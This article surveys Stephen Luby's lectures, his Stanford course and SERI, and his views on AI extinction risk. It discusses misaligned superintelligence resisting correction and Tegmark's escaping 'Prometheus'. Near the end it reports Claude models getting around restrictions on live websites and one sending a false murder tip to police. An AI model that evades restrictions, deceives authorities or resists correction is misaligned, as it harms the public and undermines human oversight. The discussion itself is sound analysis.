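# Stephen Luby's public statements on existential risk, including artificial intelligence

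## Luby's background and his 2019 lecture on human extinction

Stephen Luby is a physician and epidemiologist at Stanford University. He has spent most of his career on infectious disease in low-income countries, and since at least 2016 he has lectured on the possibility that humanity could go extinct this century. In 2019 he and Paul Edwards, a scholar of climate change and nuclear war, began teaching a Stanford course on preventing human extinction. In 2020 they launched the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which supports students and researchers working on these dangers. Luby has made few public statements on the subject. They consist of several lectures, some interviews with Stanford's press office and student newspaper, and a magazine interview in June 2026. They cover nuclear war, engineered pandemics (those caused by deliberately made or modified pathogens), environmental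 destruction, and artificial intelligence.

Luby grew up in Omaha, Nebraska, at the site of an air command base. According to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020), he wrote that the base was particularly vulnerable to Soviet nuclear missiles, and this danger started him thinking about extinction. His profile in Stanford Woods Institute for the Environment's *Stephen Luby* lists a philosophy degree from Creighton University in 1981, a medical degree from the University of Texas in 1986, and epidemiology training at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) until 1992. The programme of Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Stanford Existential Risks Conference, April 20-22, 2023* (2023) records that he worked at the Aga Khan University in Karachi, Pakistan, from 1993 to 1998, and directed the Centre for Communicable Diseases at icddr,b,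 an international health research centre in Dhaka, Bangladesh, from 2004 to 2012. He joined Stanford in 2012. According to University at Buffalo's *2016*, his best-known research showed how much handwashing reduces disease in low-income countries, how the Nipah virus spreads in Bangladesh, and how unsafe injections transmit hepatitis C.

In Stanford News' *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord* (2020), Luby said that he had wrestled with existential risks for years, and that this led him in medical school to concentrate on infectious disease and global health. This is a reporter's paraphrase of what Luby recalled more than thirty years later, but it fits the Omaha story.

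### What counts as an existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which civilization could not recover. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm worldwide, whether or not recovery is possible. People in the field often blur the two terms. So did the student reporter who covered SERI's launch in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020), defining global catastrophic risks as threats to destroy civilization or drive the species extinct. Luby said in the article that in the worst cases short of extinction, humanity would "lose all our scientific understanding, all our art" and become largely illiterate, with "no hope of recovery".

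This is a demanding standard. The Black Death emptied whole cities in late medieval Europe, but Europe recovered. By Luby's description, it was one of several catastrophes in history rather than an existential catastrophe.

Luby also told The Stanford Daily that humans could not destroy civilization "until the advent of nuclear arsenals". His public statements on extinction accordingly focus on threats that people have created, most of them within living memory.

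### The lecture of February 2019

Luby gave a free public lecture, "Can our collective efforts avert imminent human extinction?", at Stanford on 13 February 2019, according to Meetup's *Can We Avert Imminent Human Extinction?* (2019). He had given a similarly titled talk, "Can Public Health Efforts Avert Imminent Human Extinction?", in Buffalo, New York, in September 2016. That talk appears in University at Buffalo's *Department of Epidemiology and Environmental Health Seminar Series* (2016).

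The published account of the lecture is a short Stanford article, *What's likely to cause human extinction*. It is nearly all paraphrase and quotes four sentences of the talk. A recording also seems to exist. A video site that carries Luby's hour-long talk *preventing human extinction as a public health priority* also lists a 36-minute video with almost exactly the same title as the 2019 lecture.

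The notice opens by saying that 99.9% of all species that have ever lived are extinct. This is a weak reason to expect *imminent* extinction, because those species had billions of years to disappear. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the survival record of the genus *Homo* to estimate the yearly chance that natural causes wipe humans out, and put it below one in 870,000. Over the 81 years from Luby's lecture to 2100, that comes to less than one chance in 10,000. They add that their estimate gives no such assurance about risks our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear and biological warfare. Their paper therefore weakens the notice's opening argument but supports Luby's decision to spend the lecture on human-made threats.

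Luby said that by 2100 either humanity will have gone extinct, civilization will have collapsed with limited survival, or human society will be thriving. Stanford reported no probabilities for these outcomes. They don't include a world in 2100 that is much like that of 2019 and still faces the same dangers. They also leave open whether the survivors of a collapse could rebuild, a question Luby settled a year later with the phrase "no hope of recovery."

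Luby then went through a series of charts shaped like a hockey stick, with a long flat line followed by a near-vertical rise. World population was flat for most of history and shot up with the industrial revolution. Technology changed little for thousands of years, then germ theory, telephones, airplanes and the internet arrived within a few hundred. Environmental destruction followed the same curve. In Stanford's paraphrase, population growth coupled with that destruction could result in extinction or collapse. Luby's own words were, "Without a thriving biosphere, there is no human future."

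### The population curve since then

The population part of this picture has held up least well. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the world's population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, an increase of roughly a quarter over sixty years, and then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990. Today's young age structure accounts for 79% of the projected increase through 2054, because so many people are at or near childbearing age.

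Luby had better grounds for the curve in 2019 than a speaker would have today. The United Nations now puts the chance that population will peak this century at 80%, up from around 30% a decade before its 2024 forecast. Its projection for 2100 fell by 700 million people over that decade, according to United Nations' *One in four people globally live in a country whose population has* (2024). The 2024 forecast is still the current one, as United Nations' *Population Division* shows, and it may prove too high. In August 2026, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick calculated that population will peak in 2056 at about 9 billion, according to a Chinese news story on their paper, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They think that global fertility may already have fallen below the level at which each generation replaces itself.

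Slower population growth weakens the lecture's argument less than one might expect, because environmental damage also depends on how much each person consumes and throws away. If damage per person stayed the same, the yearly total would rise by about a quarter by the 2080s under the UN's population projections, and by about a tenth by 2056 under those of Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick. Population growth can therefore no longer drive a near-vertical rise in damage, which would have to come from rising consumption. A level population can still do a great deal of harm, since carbon dioxide accumulates and lost species do not return. But the lecture needed to show how a badly damaged biosphere would lead to everyone's death, and Stanford's account doesn't include that step. Luby's sentence about a thriving biosphere asserts the link without explaining it. Collapse with limited survival looks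 more plausible than extinction.

The hockey-stick curve of population looked unstoppable, but growth slowed, so a curve's past shape is poor evidence of where it will go next. In principle, the same is true of technology. But Luby's case about technology in the lecture did not rest on the curve alone. He also described particular things people could do with technology, none of which requires a growing population.

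### Weapons, pathogens and paperclips

Humans have recently acquired the means to destroy each other with nuclear weapons and with lethal synthetic biology, meaning organisms or viruses that people design or alter. Luby's example was the gene-editing technique CRISPR, which could help eradicate disease but could also be used to modify bird flu so that it travels through the air. On who would do such a thing, he said, "There's no shortage of sociopaths." Influenza viruses are among his own research subjects, according to Stanford Bio-X's *Bio-X Affiliated Faculty*.

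The argument depends on the premise that some people will always want to cause a pandemic. Engineering one takes both the motive and the means. If people with the motive are always around, only their lack of means protects everyone else, and every advance that makes biotechnology cheaper and easier weakens that protection. The premise can be doubted, because a sociopath who wants money or power has no use for a plague that spares nobody. Still, a handful of exceptions would be enough, and there have been some. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, tried and failed to make an anthrax weapon in the 1990s. The astrophysicist Martin Rees made much the same case in Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026). Outsiders can detect the building of a nuclear weapon, he said, but "a lone person in a lab can create a pathogen".

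On AI, Luby told his audience that a machine only has to be competent, not evil, to threaten humanity. He illustrated this with the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. Someone programs a machine to produce as many paperclips as possible. That goal gives no weight to human survival, so a sufficiently capable machine might convert all living matter, including people, into paperclips. Such a machine is a misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. In this case, they wanted paperclips but did not want people destroyed to make them. The machine would also have to be a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at almost all intellectual tasks.

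The paperclip example shows that a machine could cause harm on the largest scale without malice, contrary to what films about robots tend to suggest. It does not show that anyone is likely to build such a machine, or how a machine built to make paperclips would gain enough power to consume the biosphere. Stanford reported no argument from Luby on either point. Meetup's notice also lists "cheap autonomous weapons" as a separate threat. That threat would come from people who use AI to kill, so the concern about sociopaths applies to it.

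Luby blamed part of the danger on people's short-term thinking, their unrealistic optimism, and their search for a single remedy that will cure everything. He still ended on an optimistic note. "I think humanity is all right," he said. "And I'm willing to lean in to protect a human future." Stanford took this as a firm yes to the question in the title, but his words were more modest. "All right" sounds like a judgment on whether people are worth saving, and "willing to lean in" is an offer of effort. He didn't predict that the effort would succeed, so his ending is at least consistent with his warning about optimism.

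### Why universities should lead

Luby thought that much of the effort should come from universities, and he reached that view by striking out the alternatives. Set out in steps, with the unspoken one at the top, the argument runs:

- Some kind of institution has to lead in protecting humanity from these threats.
- Governments tend to be short-sighted.
- Non-governmental organizations (NGOs) tend to have limited resources.
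- Corporations have no incentive to protect humanity.
- Universities have expertise in many fields, a commitment to interdisciplinary research, and a large supply of young people with fresh ideas.
- Therefore universities may be best suited to lead.

This kind of argument works only if the list of candidates is complete and the remaining candidate would pass the tests that the others failed, and both conditions are doubtful here.

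Luby's experience gave him reason to believe that governments are short-sighted. In more than 25 years of public health work in low-income countries, he often met political and governance difficulties that undermined it, according to *Stephen P. Luby*, his biography from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law. Yet the best counterexample also comes from his own field, where governments worked together for more than a decade until they had eradicated smallpox. Universities cannot replace even short-sighted governments, because they cannot dismantle warheads or outlaw experiments. Rees, who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, called such centres "a small step" in Physics Today and wanted these threats higher on governments' agendas.

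The history of Luby's own initiative weakens the claim about NGOs, because philanthropic organizations had the money that the university initiative needed. By June 2022 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had given SERI more than $1.5 million, and two smaller funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Effective Altruism Funds, had given $125,000 and $60,000, according to EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. SERI's budget was also limited. It planned to fund 10 to 20 student summer projects in 2020 at $7,500 each, and The Stanford Daily reported that accepting every proposal would have taken millions of dollars that SERI did not have. Many NGOs are surely poor, but if a lack of money disqualifies them, it also counts against a program like SERI.

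Luby's strongest point is about corporations. A company that lowers the risk of extinction pays the full cost but gets a tiny share of the benefit, which goes to everyone alive and everyone born later. Laws, liability and investors can change that incentive. According to Physics Today, a researcher at the Cambridge centre developed a bond index that helps large investors avoid fossil fuels or AI if they choose. But these pressures come from outside the company, and the need for them tends to confirm Luby's point.

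The conclusion fits AI worst. Companies hold the strongest models and the computing power to train them, so academics who want to study those models depend on whatever access the companies allow. Governments have also become involved, with Britain setting up an institute to test advanced AI in 2023, four years after Luby spoke. University researchers can criticize a product without a stake in its sales, and universities can bring together computer scientists, political scientists and epidemiologists. These advantages support a role for universities as critics and advisers, but fall well short of showing that they should lead. Existing centres seem to see their work in similar terms. Cambridge researchers have embedded in government agencies to pass on their findings. According to Physics Today, in 2026 there were still only "a handful of centers" anywhere that dealt with several existential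 risks at once.

The list of candidates also has a gap. Luby returned to the theme in April 2022 with an online lecture for the University of Louisville. The university's announcement, *Preventing Human Extinction as a Public Health Priority* (2022), calls on "the global public health community" to take these threats seriously. That community includes health ministries, charities, research hospitals and universities. Luby has worked in several parts of it, at a US government agency, an international research centre, and universities in Pakistan and California. His career suggests that different institutions should share the work, more than that any one of them should lead it.

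Luby gave a better reason in 2020, one that did not depend on ruling out governments and companies. He told Stanford News that Stanford was "training leaders for the future", so he thought he could put together a class to say that these issues deserve to be taken seriously. If the people who will run ministries, companies and charities go to university first, then the short-sightedness of governments and the weak incentives of companies are reasons to teach their future staff. Luby had written to Edwards about such a class in the summer of 2017, and they first taught it in the spring of 2019, shortly after the lecture.

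## The Stanford course on preventing human extinction

Edwards had never met Luby before Luby emailed him about the course. He told The Stanford Daily that Stanford had just hired him and he was still in Ann Arbor, Michigan, when Luby wrote to ask if he wanted to teach a course on preventing human extinction. He said he accepted within half an hour. *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (Anchorage Daily News, 2023) dates his work on developing the class to 2018, which fits if planning took up the following year. Edwards had studied the role of computers in nuclear war and then spent 30 years on climate change. Neither he nor Luby was an AI researcher, but they included AI as the fourth threat on the course.

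The instructors expected 40 students in spring 2019 and got almost 100, according to Stanford News, and about as many came the next year. The course, THINK 65, was part of Thinking Matters, a first-year requirement that students could meet with any of several courses. The turnout therefore shows that the subject was popular among those options, but it is weaker evidence of interest than if students had taken the course as an extra.

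### Nineteen lectures

The syllabus for the second year, Stanford University's *Preventing Human Extinction* (2020), lists 19 lectures, all on Zoom because of the pandemic.

| Week | Lectures | Lecturer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approaching existential threats; "wicked problems" that have no permanent solution | Both; Edwards |
| 2 | Infectious disease; synthetic biology | Luby |
| 3 | Nuclear weapons and nuclear winter; arms control | Edwards |
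| 4 | Planetary boundaries; coping with climate change | Edwards |
| 5 | Artificial intelligence, first lecture; cognitive biases | Luby |
| 6 | Artificial intelligence, second lecture; forecasting | Luby; both |
| 7 | Complex systems; silver buckshot | Edwards |
| 8 | Should we try to prevent human extinction? | Luby |
| 9 | Making daunting problems tractable; resilience against several threats | Luby; both |
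| 10 | Fiction; personal pathways | Michaela Bronstein; both |

Only eight of the 19 lectures covered particular threats, with two lectures on each of four threats. Most of the others were about why people find such threats hard to think about and what people could do about them. Luby gave the lectures on bias, on whether extinction matters and on whether the problems are tractable, so he taught much of the philosophical side of the course. A term-long written project made up 60% of the grade. One student worked on nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and another on how a misaligned AI might cause extinction.

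For the lecture on synthetic biology, Luby assigned a 2017 news report from *Science* about Canadian researchers who had rebuilt an extinct poxvirus for $100,000 using mail-order DNA. The syllabus includes the question of how to counteract "low-cost, widely available threats". His 2019 remark about sociopaths reflected the same worry. The low cost makes the work look easier than it was, because the researchers were experienced virologists. But such work requires less skill as methods improve, so the example supports Luby's concern about the trend better than it supports alarm about what any amateur could do today.

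In week 8 he asked whether it matters if humans go extinct sooner rather than later. The readings include two different reasons for thinking that it does. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a full life but that everyone else will die 30 days after them. Many projects, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would then seem pointless, which suggests that much of what people value now depends on others living after them. Jason Matheny, in a 2007 article in *Risk Analysis*, counts the future lives that extinction would prevent and reasons that even a small cut in the risk can be worth a great deal. Scheffler's argument requires only a few more generations, while Matheny's depends on giving weight to people who may never exist, a premise that many philosophers reject.

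### Extinction as a "thinking problem"

Luby taught the subject at a university partly to train future leaders. He also told Stanford News that a university was a useful place to treat catastrophic risk as "a thinking problem", and asked how anyone can predict the future when the threats are unlikely but would have severe consequences.

Epidemiologists usually estimate a risk by counting cases, but the risk of human extinction is hard to estimate because it has never happened, and nobody would survive to record it if it did. Suppose the yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills everyone is either one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. By 2020, the world had gone 75 years since Hiroshima without such a war. The chance of that is about 93% at the higher risk and 99% at the lower one, so the record barely helps to choose between them. Yet averaged over time, the higher risk amounts to roughly 8 million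 deaths a year and the lower one to 800,000.

Luby concluded that students need the sciences and the humanities together. Climate models can estimate how soot from burning cities would affect harvests, but they cannot settle what to believe when the evidence is this thin, or how much it would matter if humanity ended. Luby wanted students to approach such questions "philosophically and epistemologically", which includes asking what anyone can know about them.

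*The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a paper on how ordinary people judge human extinction, mentions another explanation for neglect besides errors in thinking. Reducing a global risk is a public good, meaning that it protects people whether or not they contribute. Someone who fully understands the danger may therefore still leave the effort to others. Teaching people to reason better does not remove that incentive, and Luby had made a similar point about corporations in 2019.

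### Three biases, and a use for fiction

Availability bias is the tendency to judge events as more likely or more important when examples come easily to mind. It is a particular obstacle with extinction because no one remembers an example. The same paper reports the argument that this bias leads people to neglect new kinds of risk and very large catastrophes, which are rare. Luby's own examples were nuclear winter, the cold and dark that smoke from a nuclear war could cause, and a world eight degrees warmer. He said that both are hard to picture and that "good academic peer-reviewed left-brain reading" does little to help.

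Luby and Edwards assigned stories because "having a story can help counter availability bias," Luby said. The literary scholar Michaela Bronstein gave the lecture on fiction, for which students read David Mitchell's "The Siphoners" and two other stories from a collection about a damaged planet. In the week on nuclear war, they read Ray Bradbury's "There Will Come Soft Rains", in which an automated house keeps cooking and cleaning for a family killed in a nuclear war.

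A story makes one future easy to imagine, and availability bias then leads readers to overrate that future compared with others that no novelist has described. The course's own reading for the lecture on forecasting supports this objection to using stories. Students read "The Illusion of Understanding", a chapter in Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which warns that people put too much trust in a coherent story. Fiction can get a reader to take nuclear winter seriously, but it doesn't show how likely nuclear winter is. Luby claimed only that a story "can help", and the lecture on forecasting gave students some protection against taking the stories as predictions.

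Stanford News also lists short-term thinking and optimism among the biases covered in the course, but quotes no example of either from Luby. For short-term thinking, his reading list includes part of a psychology review about how imagining future events changes people's choices between the present and the future. In experiments of this kind, people who picture a specific event in their own future tend to become more willing to wait for a larger reward. If that effect carries over, fiction may work against short-term thinking too. This is very uncertain, since waiting a few weeks for money is very different from caring about the year 2100.

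The reading on optimism is Kahneman's chapter about entrepreneurs who overrate their chances. The teachers want students to be less confident that things will turn out well but still believe that effort is worthwhile. These aims are compatible as long as students distinguish the size of a danger from how much anyone can do to reduce it. Edwards said that they designed the course "to never talk only about the problem". Always moving on to solutions may blur the distinction between the two, however, because a list of untried remedies can make a danger feel smaller.

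### Silver buckshot

Luby complained that "most popular movies are hero movies," in which a lone hero solves the problem with one silver bullet. He described existential risks as "deep societal problems" that people have to work on collectively. He and Edwards taught students to look for "silver buckshot" instead, meaning many partial measures used together.

Several modest measures can together reduce a risk substantially. If five measures each cut a risk by 20% and work independently, about a third of the original risk remains (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In his lecture on the subject, Edwards added that one way to choose among measures is to look for levers that are "easy to pull, hard to reverse". For example, a policy that creates its own supporters may survive a change of government.

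But the arithmetic assumes independence, and one of Luby's own studies shows how that assumption can fail. In a large trial that he led in rural Bangladesh, published in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2018, some households received water treatment, better latrines and handwashing stations together, while others received only one of these. The combination reduced diarrhoea in children no more than latrines or handwashing did alone, perhaps because each measure blocked much the same infections. The combined effect of partial measures therefore needs to be tested.

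The smallpox vaccine came close to being a silver bullet, although eradication also required finding cases and tracing their contacts across whole countries. The better argument for buckshot is that nobody knows in advance which measure will work, so using several protects against having picked the wrong one, even if their effects overlap.

The same idea applies to institutions. For his lecture on tractable problems, Luby assigned a 2010 article by the political economist Elinor Ostrom. She argued that people should not wait for a single global agreement on climate change, because action at many levels, from households to nations, can achieve a good deal in the meantime. Her view is in tension with Luby's 2019 argument that universities may be best suited to lead. Ostrom's view is more convincing and closer to silver buckshot.

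### The judgment on COVID-19

The 2020 class began in April, a few weeks into the first lockdowns. The syllabus already included a pandemic, and Luby and Edwards added discussion of pandemics, but they did not treat COVID-19 as an existential threat. Edwards wrote to The Stanford Daily that it was "very dangerous and disruptive" but "not an extinction risk". According to Stanford News, both men think such a risk is more likely to come from a synthetic or engineered disease.

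They made this judgment early, and it has held up. It also follows from Luby's own standard, since the world could recover from COVID-19. Stanford News gives no reason for the second half, about engineered disease. The usual reason is that natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and has no tendency to produce one that kills everyone. A designer could try to combine traits that rarely occur together in nature, such as high lethality and a long period of spread without symptoms, though this might not work. A natural pandemic could still be far worse than COVID-19, which is why Luby's first lecture on pandemics included "troubling natural scenarios".

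The pandemic made teaching easier. One student, Brooke Swain, said the class spent less time proving the threat existed and more on policy and on why people fail to engage. Another, Henry Bradley, called the pandemic a test of preparedness for something much deadlier and said "we failed miserably".

Luby said he had always gone back to the 1918 flu in his teaching as "the most salient event", but would use COVID-19 from then on. The switch has a drawback that follows from his lecture on bias. By most estimates, the 1918 flu killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, while COVID-19 killed well under 1%. Students who remember COVID-19 will find pandemics easy to imagine, but may think of them as something most people get through at home. The 1918 flu is less vivid but gives a better idea of how bad a pandemic can be, so it would make sense to teach both.

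### What public health adds

Luby has called preventing extinction a public health priority, but the accounts of the course do not quote him on what his profession brings to it, so any answer is an interpretation of what he teaches. Three habits of public health seem to carry over. Public health workers try to prevent harm, whereas clinicians mostly treat it, and extinction cannot be treated afterwards. They also look at whole populations, so they consider measures that do little for any one person. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used the term "prevention paradox" for the fact that a measure can save many lives even though almost everyone who follows it would have been fine without it. The same is true of most efforts against existential risk. Finally, public health workers rarely rely on one measure, which may be why silver buckshot came naturally to Luby, although Edwards gave the lectures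 on it.

Public health researchers learn from repeated events, by trying something in one district and comparing it with the next. This method works poorly for human extinction because there is no second planet to serve as a control group.

In a recent paper from Cambridge, *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies*, Armitage argues that the two fields share the aims of protecting populations and reducing health inequities, and that their separation is a missed opportunity. Armitage covers natural dangers such as supervolcanoes and asteroids alongside the four threats that Luby teaches. The argument about protecting populations is sound. The argument about inequity works for famines and pandemics, which hit the poor hardest, but hardly for extinction, which would leave no one better off than anyone else. It is an argument about the wider category of global catastrophic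 risk.

Armitage wants an established profession to widen its work, whereas Luby teaches first-year students who may never work in health, and he begins with the reasons why people ignore these threats. Luby has also given similar talks to public health audiences since 2016, though. *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* points to an older precedent, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985 for teaching the public what a nuclear war would do to health. But the field has little money for such work. In an online appeal, *Funding APC for BMJ Global Health paper on public health*, Armitage wrote that *BMJ Global Health* had accepted the paper but would not publish it without a fee of £1,790, which neither the department nor the college could pay.

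### Whether the course works, and what it has become

Vinjai Vale, who took the course in its first year, said it led him to the problems of artificial intelligence. Rashid Al-Abri, who took it in 2020, said he now noticed the biases from class while scrolling through social media. These remarks are encouraging, but reporters chose whom to quote, and noticing a bias in other people's posts is easier than correcting one's own judgment. Enrolment figures measure only interest. Stanford could test whether the course improves judgment by giving its students forecasting questions before and after, and giving the same questions to students on another course. Finding out whether it changes behaviour would take years. In *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a recommendation to donors, the charity Founders Pledge likewise expects the wider programme's impact to be "diffuse and slow".

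Stanford still offers the course, now as COLLEGE 107, and Stanford University's *Catastrophic Risks and Solutions (CRS)* lists it for spring 2027 with Luby as the instructor. It is a core course for a concentration that Edwards's Science, Technology and Society programme created as a spin-off, and which also covers smaller disasters such as earthquakes. Stanford University's *Global Perspectives* also names only Luby, while Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Courses* still names both Luby and Edwards. The university's schedule is the better guide to who will teach the course.

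The four threats are the same as in 2020. The newer description on the initiative's site adds political and economic barriers to the psychological, social and epistemological ones, and no longer mentions role-playing. The added barriers are an improvement because they account for people who see a danger clearly but have reasons to do nothing about it. The description also supplements the old statistic about 99.9% of species with a closer comparison, the extinction of 12 species of the genus *Homo*. Separate specialized classes on AI safety and AI governance have also developed around the course.

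### The founding of SERI

Luby and Edwards launched the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative on 15 May 2020, midway through the second year's lectures. It was based at the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, and The Stanford Daily described it as an alliance of Edwards's programme, the Center for International Security and Cooperation, Stanford Global Health, and the local effective altruism community. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, and it funds work on existential risk and recruits people to do it. About 20 undergraduates took part at the start, some from the course and some from the student effective altruism group.

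According to Luby, after the first class drew so many students, he and his colleague heard from someone in effective altruism and from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with close ties to the movement. Those conversations led to the plan to build "skills and capacities" among students who took catastrophic risk seriously. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University* records a grant of $250,000 in December 2019, before the initiative began, for student education about global catastrophic risks. In January 2021 Open Philanthropy gave another $1.5 million over two years for fellowships, research, career development, a speaker series and faculty support. A later gift of $630,000, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative general support*, brings the total to $2.38 million.

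None of this shows that the funder shaped what Luby taught, and the course had already run once before the first grant. But the initiative depended heavily on outside money. Founders Pledge said that Edwards had no tenured post at Stanford and that grants and gifts supported his work, so the charity suggested that donors contribute $100,000 a year towards his salary.

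## His statements on AI, and how he places it among other threats

Luby gave both of the course's AI lectures, on 4 and 11 May 2020. The Stanford University syllabus lists his topics and readings, which show what questions he thought mattered, but it doesn't include his conclusions.

### The two lectures of May 2020

Luby began with narrow AI, systems that do one kind of task, and the harm people can do with them. Students read a Vox article by Kelsey Piper on autonomous weapons and an essay by Elsa Kania on what China's ambitions in AI mean for democracy. He then turned to artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most intellectual work about as well as a person, and how it could lead to superintelligence.

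Luby asked, among other questions, whether an AI can have goals. The argument about misaligned AI requires that it can, but only in a weak sense. A chess program has no wishes, but it picks moves that lead to checkmate, and its opponent plays better by treating it as if it wanted to win.

A week later he covered the possible outcomes of superintelligence, myths about it, and the "limited opportunity to learn from experience" with it. That limited opportunity is the main reason to treat AI differently from most technologies. Engineers made flying safe largely by studying crashes. But a superintelligence with the wrong goal would have a reason to stop people from correcting it, since it would no longer pursue that goal afterward, and it might be capable enough to succeed. People might then have no chance to recover from the first serious failure and learn from it. All extinction threats lack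 past cases to study, but a superintelligence, unlike a virus, could also plan against the people trying to contain it.

The argument is weaker if AI improves gradually, because less capable systems should then fail first, in ways that people can survive and study. How much people can learn from those failures depends on whether stronger systems fail in the same way. For example, engineers get little practice at finding hidden faults by studying a model too weak to hide them. "Limited" therefore seems about right, and "no opportunity" would have been too strong.

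### Misuse and misalignment

The Stanford Daily called the course's fourth threat "misaligned artificial intelligence", but Luby's readings also cover malevolent use, in which someone deliberately uses AI to do harm, such as a murderous government with autonomous weapons. A misaligned AI, such as the paperclip machine, can do harm that nobody wanted.

The main text for the second lecture, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, opens with a tale in which a small team secretly builds a powerful AI called Prometheus and uses it to take over the world. In a later chapter, which Luby also assigned, Prometheus escapes from its makers.

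Misalignment and malevolent use need different remedies. Keeping a powerful AI away from dangerous people does not stop it from pursuing the wrong goal. A perfectly obedient AI would solve misalignment but make malevolent use worse, because it would also obey the sociopaths Luby mentioned in 2019.

### The statement of May 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Luby is listed as a professor of medicine at Stanford, under "Other Notable Figures", the heading for most signatories who were not AI scientists. Other signatories include Tegmark, Martin Rees and Alan Robock, whose article on nuclear winter was among the course readings.

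Signing the statement committed Luby to very little about how likely extinction is, so his own estimate could be almost anything above zero. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, another signatory, told Fortune (2026) that the chance is "not zero" and that anything more would be "just me guessing". Geoffrey Hinton, whose name comes first on the list, has put it at 10% to 20% within three decades.

### The critics and the "EA Kool-Aid"

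Luby's best-known remark on AI comes from a July 2023 Washington Post report, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted. The reporter wrote that he "seems to find" the arguments about rogue AI persuasive, and that he had already changed the order of his AI lessons to help students see the imminent risks. The report doesn't specify which lessons he moved. "Imminent" could refer to existing harms, such as autonomous weapons, or to superintelligence arriving soon. Luby added that no one needs to "drink the EA [effective altruism] Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns.

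When he spoke, critics were calling the AI safety movement unscientific and closer to a religion than to research. Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's work on ethical AI, said "the conversation is just hijacked." She and other AI ethicists argued that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending and companies that use artists' work without paying for it. The investor Marc Andreessen complained instead that such fears would slow the technology down.

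Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that algorithmic racism and the theoretical risks both come from AI that doesn't behave as its programmers intended. His explanation fits the mortgage example but not that of the artists, because the companies fully intended to use their work.

Luby's remark fairly answers the charge of religion. An argument can be sound whoever made it first, and he was using the paperclip example in February 2019, ten months before Open Philanthropy's first grant for the Stanford work. But where an argument comes from affects how much scrutiny it has had. Edwards noticed that writers in the movement revise their posts in response to online comments, which works like peer review but leaves out the experts. He called it "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out." Luby's AI material relied on Bostrom and Tegmark, who are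 both close to the movement.

Gebru's complaint was about attention, which the remark does not address. A person can have good reasons to worry about extinction and still draw attention away from other concerns. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Headlines about AI destroying humanity made readers more worried about that outcome, but no less worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The experiments are good evidence about public opinion but provide little about funding. Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into training people to work on rogue AI, and some of them might otherwise have worked on the harms that Gebru described.

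Since then the worry has spread well beyond effective altruism. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that it became a "gut-level question" for lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people in September 2026. Most of them are very unlikely to have got it from a campus club. This supports Luby's point about who can have such concerns, but it isn't evidence that the concerns are correct.

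### Edwards and the humans in the loop

In the same report, Edwards disagreed with Luby, his teaching partner. He still thought climate change was a bigger threat than rogue AI, and the AI problems he called "ultraserious" were surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons. He said an AI taking over all the computers it would need to end humanity was "not happening" because there were "too many humans in the loop", and he expected that to stay true for another two or three decades. But ChatGPT had convinced him that there should be room to think about AI safety.

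His forecast runs until 2043 at the earliest, but some evidence is already available. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by the AI company Anthropic in October 2026, describes how its model Claude acted on real websites, including some US government agencies' sites, in ways the company did not intend. In most cases Claude had found a way around a restriction when it should have stopped. One Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, who complained that two months passed before anyone detected and reported it, according to The Business Times. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

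Edwards's conclusion still holds, since a false tip falls far short of seizing the world's computers, but his reason for it looks weaker. Someone who learns of an action two months later was not in the loop when it happened, and much of the appeal of AI agents is that nobody has to approve each step.

The evidence for Luby's view is mixed. A model that gets around restrictions is a small, real example of something he could teach only as a possibility in 2020. But people learned from this failure without much harm, and the company changed its practice, so the opportunity to learn from experience seems fairly good with today's systems. His phrase was about superintelligence, however, and these incidents cannot test whether it holds there.

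In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested more directly whether AI can help people make dangerous pathogens. They had 153 novices attempt biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with help from AI models. The help made no significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks. This supports Edwards a little, because someone still has to do the lab work, and it counts against the idea that 2025 chatbots could enable an amateur to do a virologist's work.

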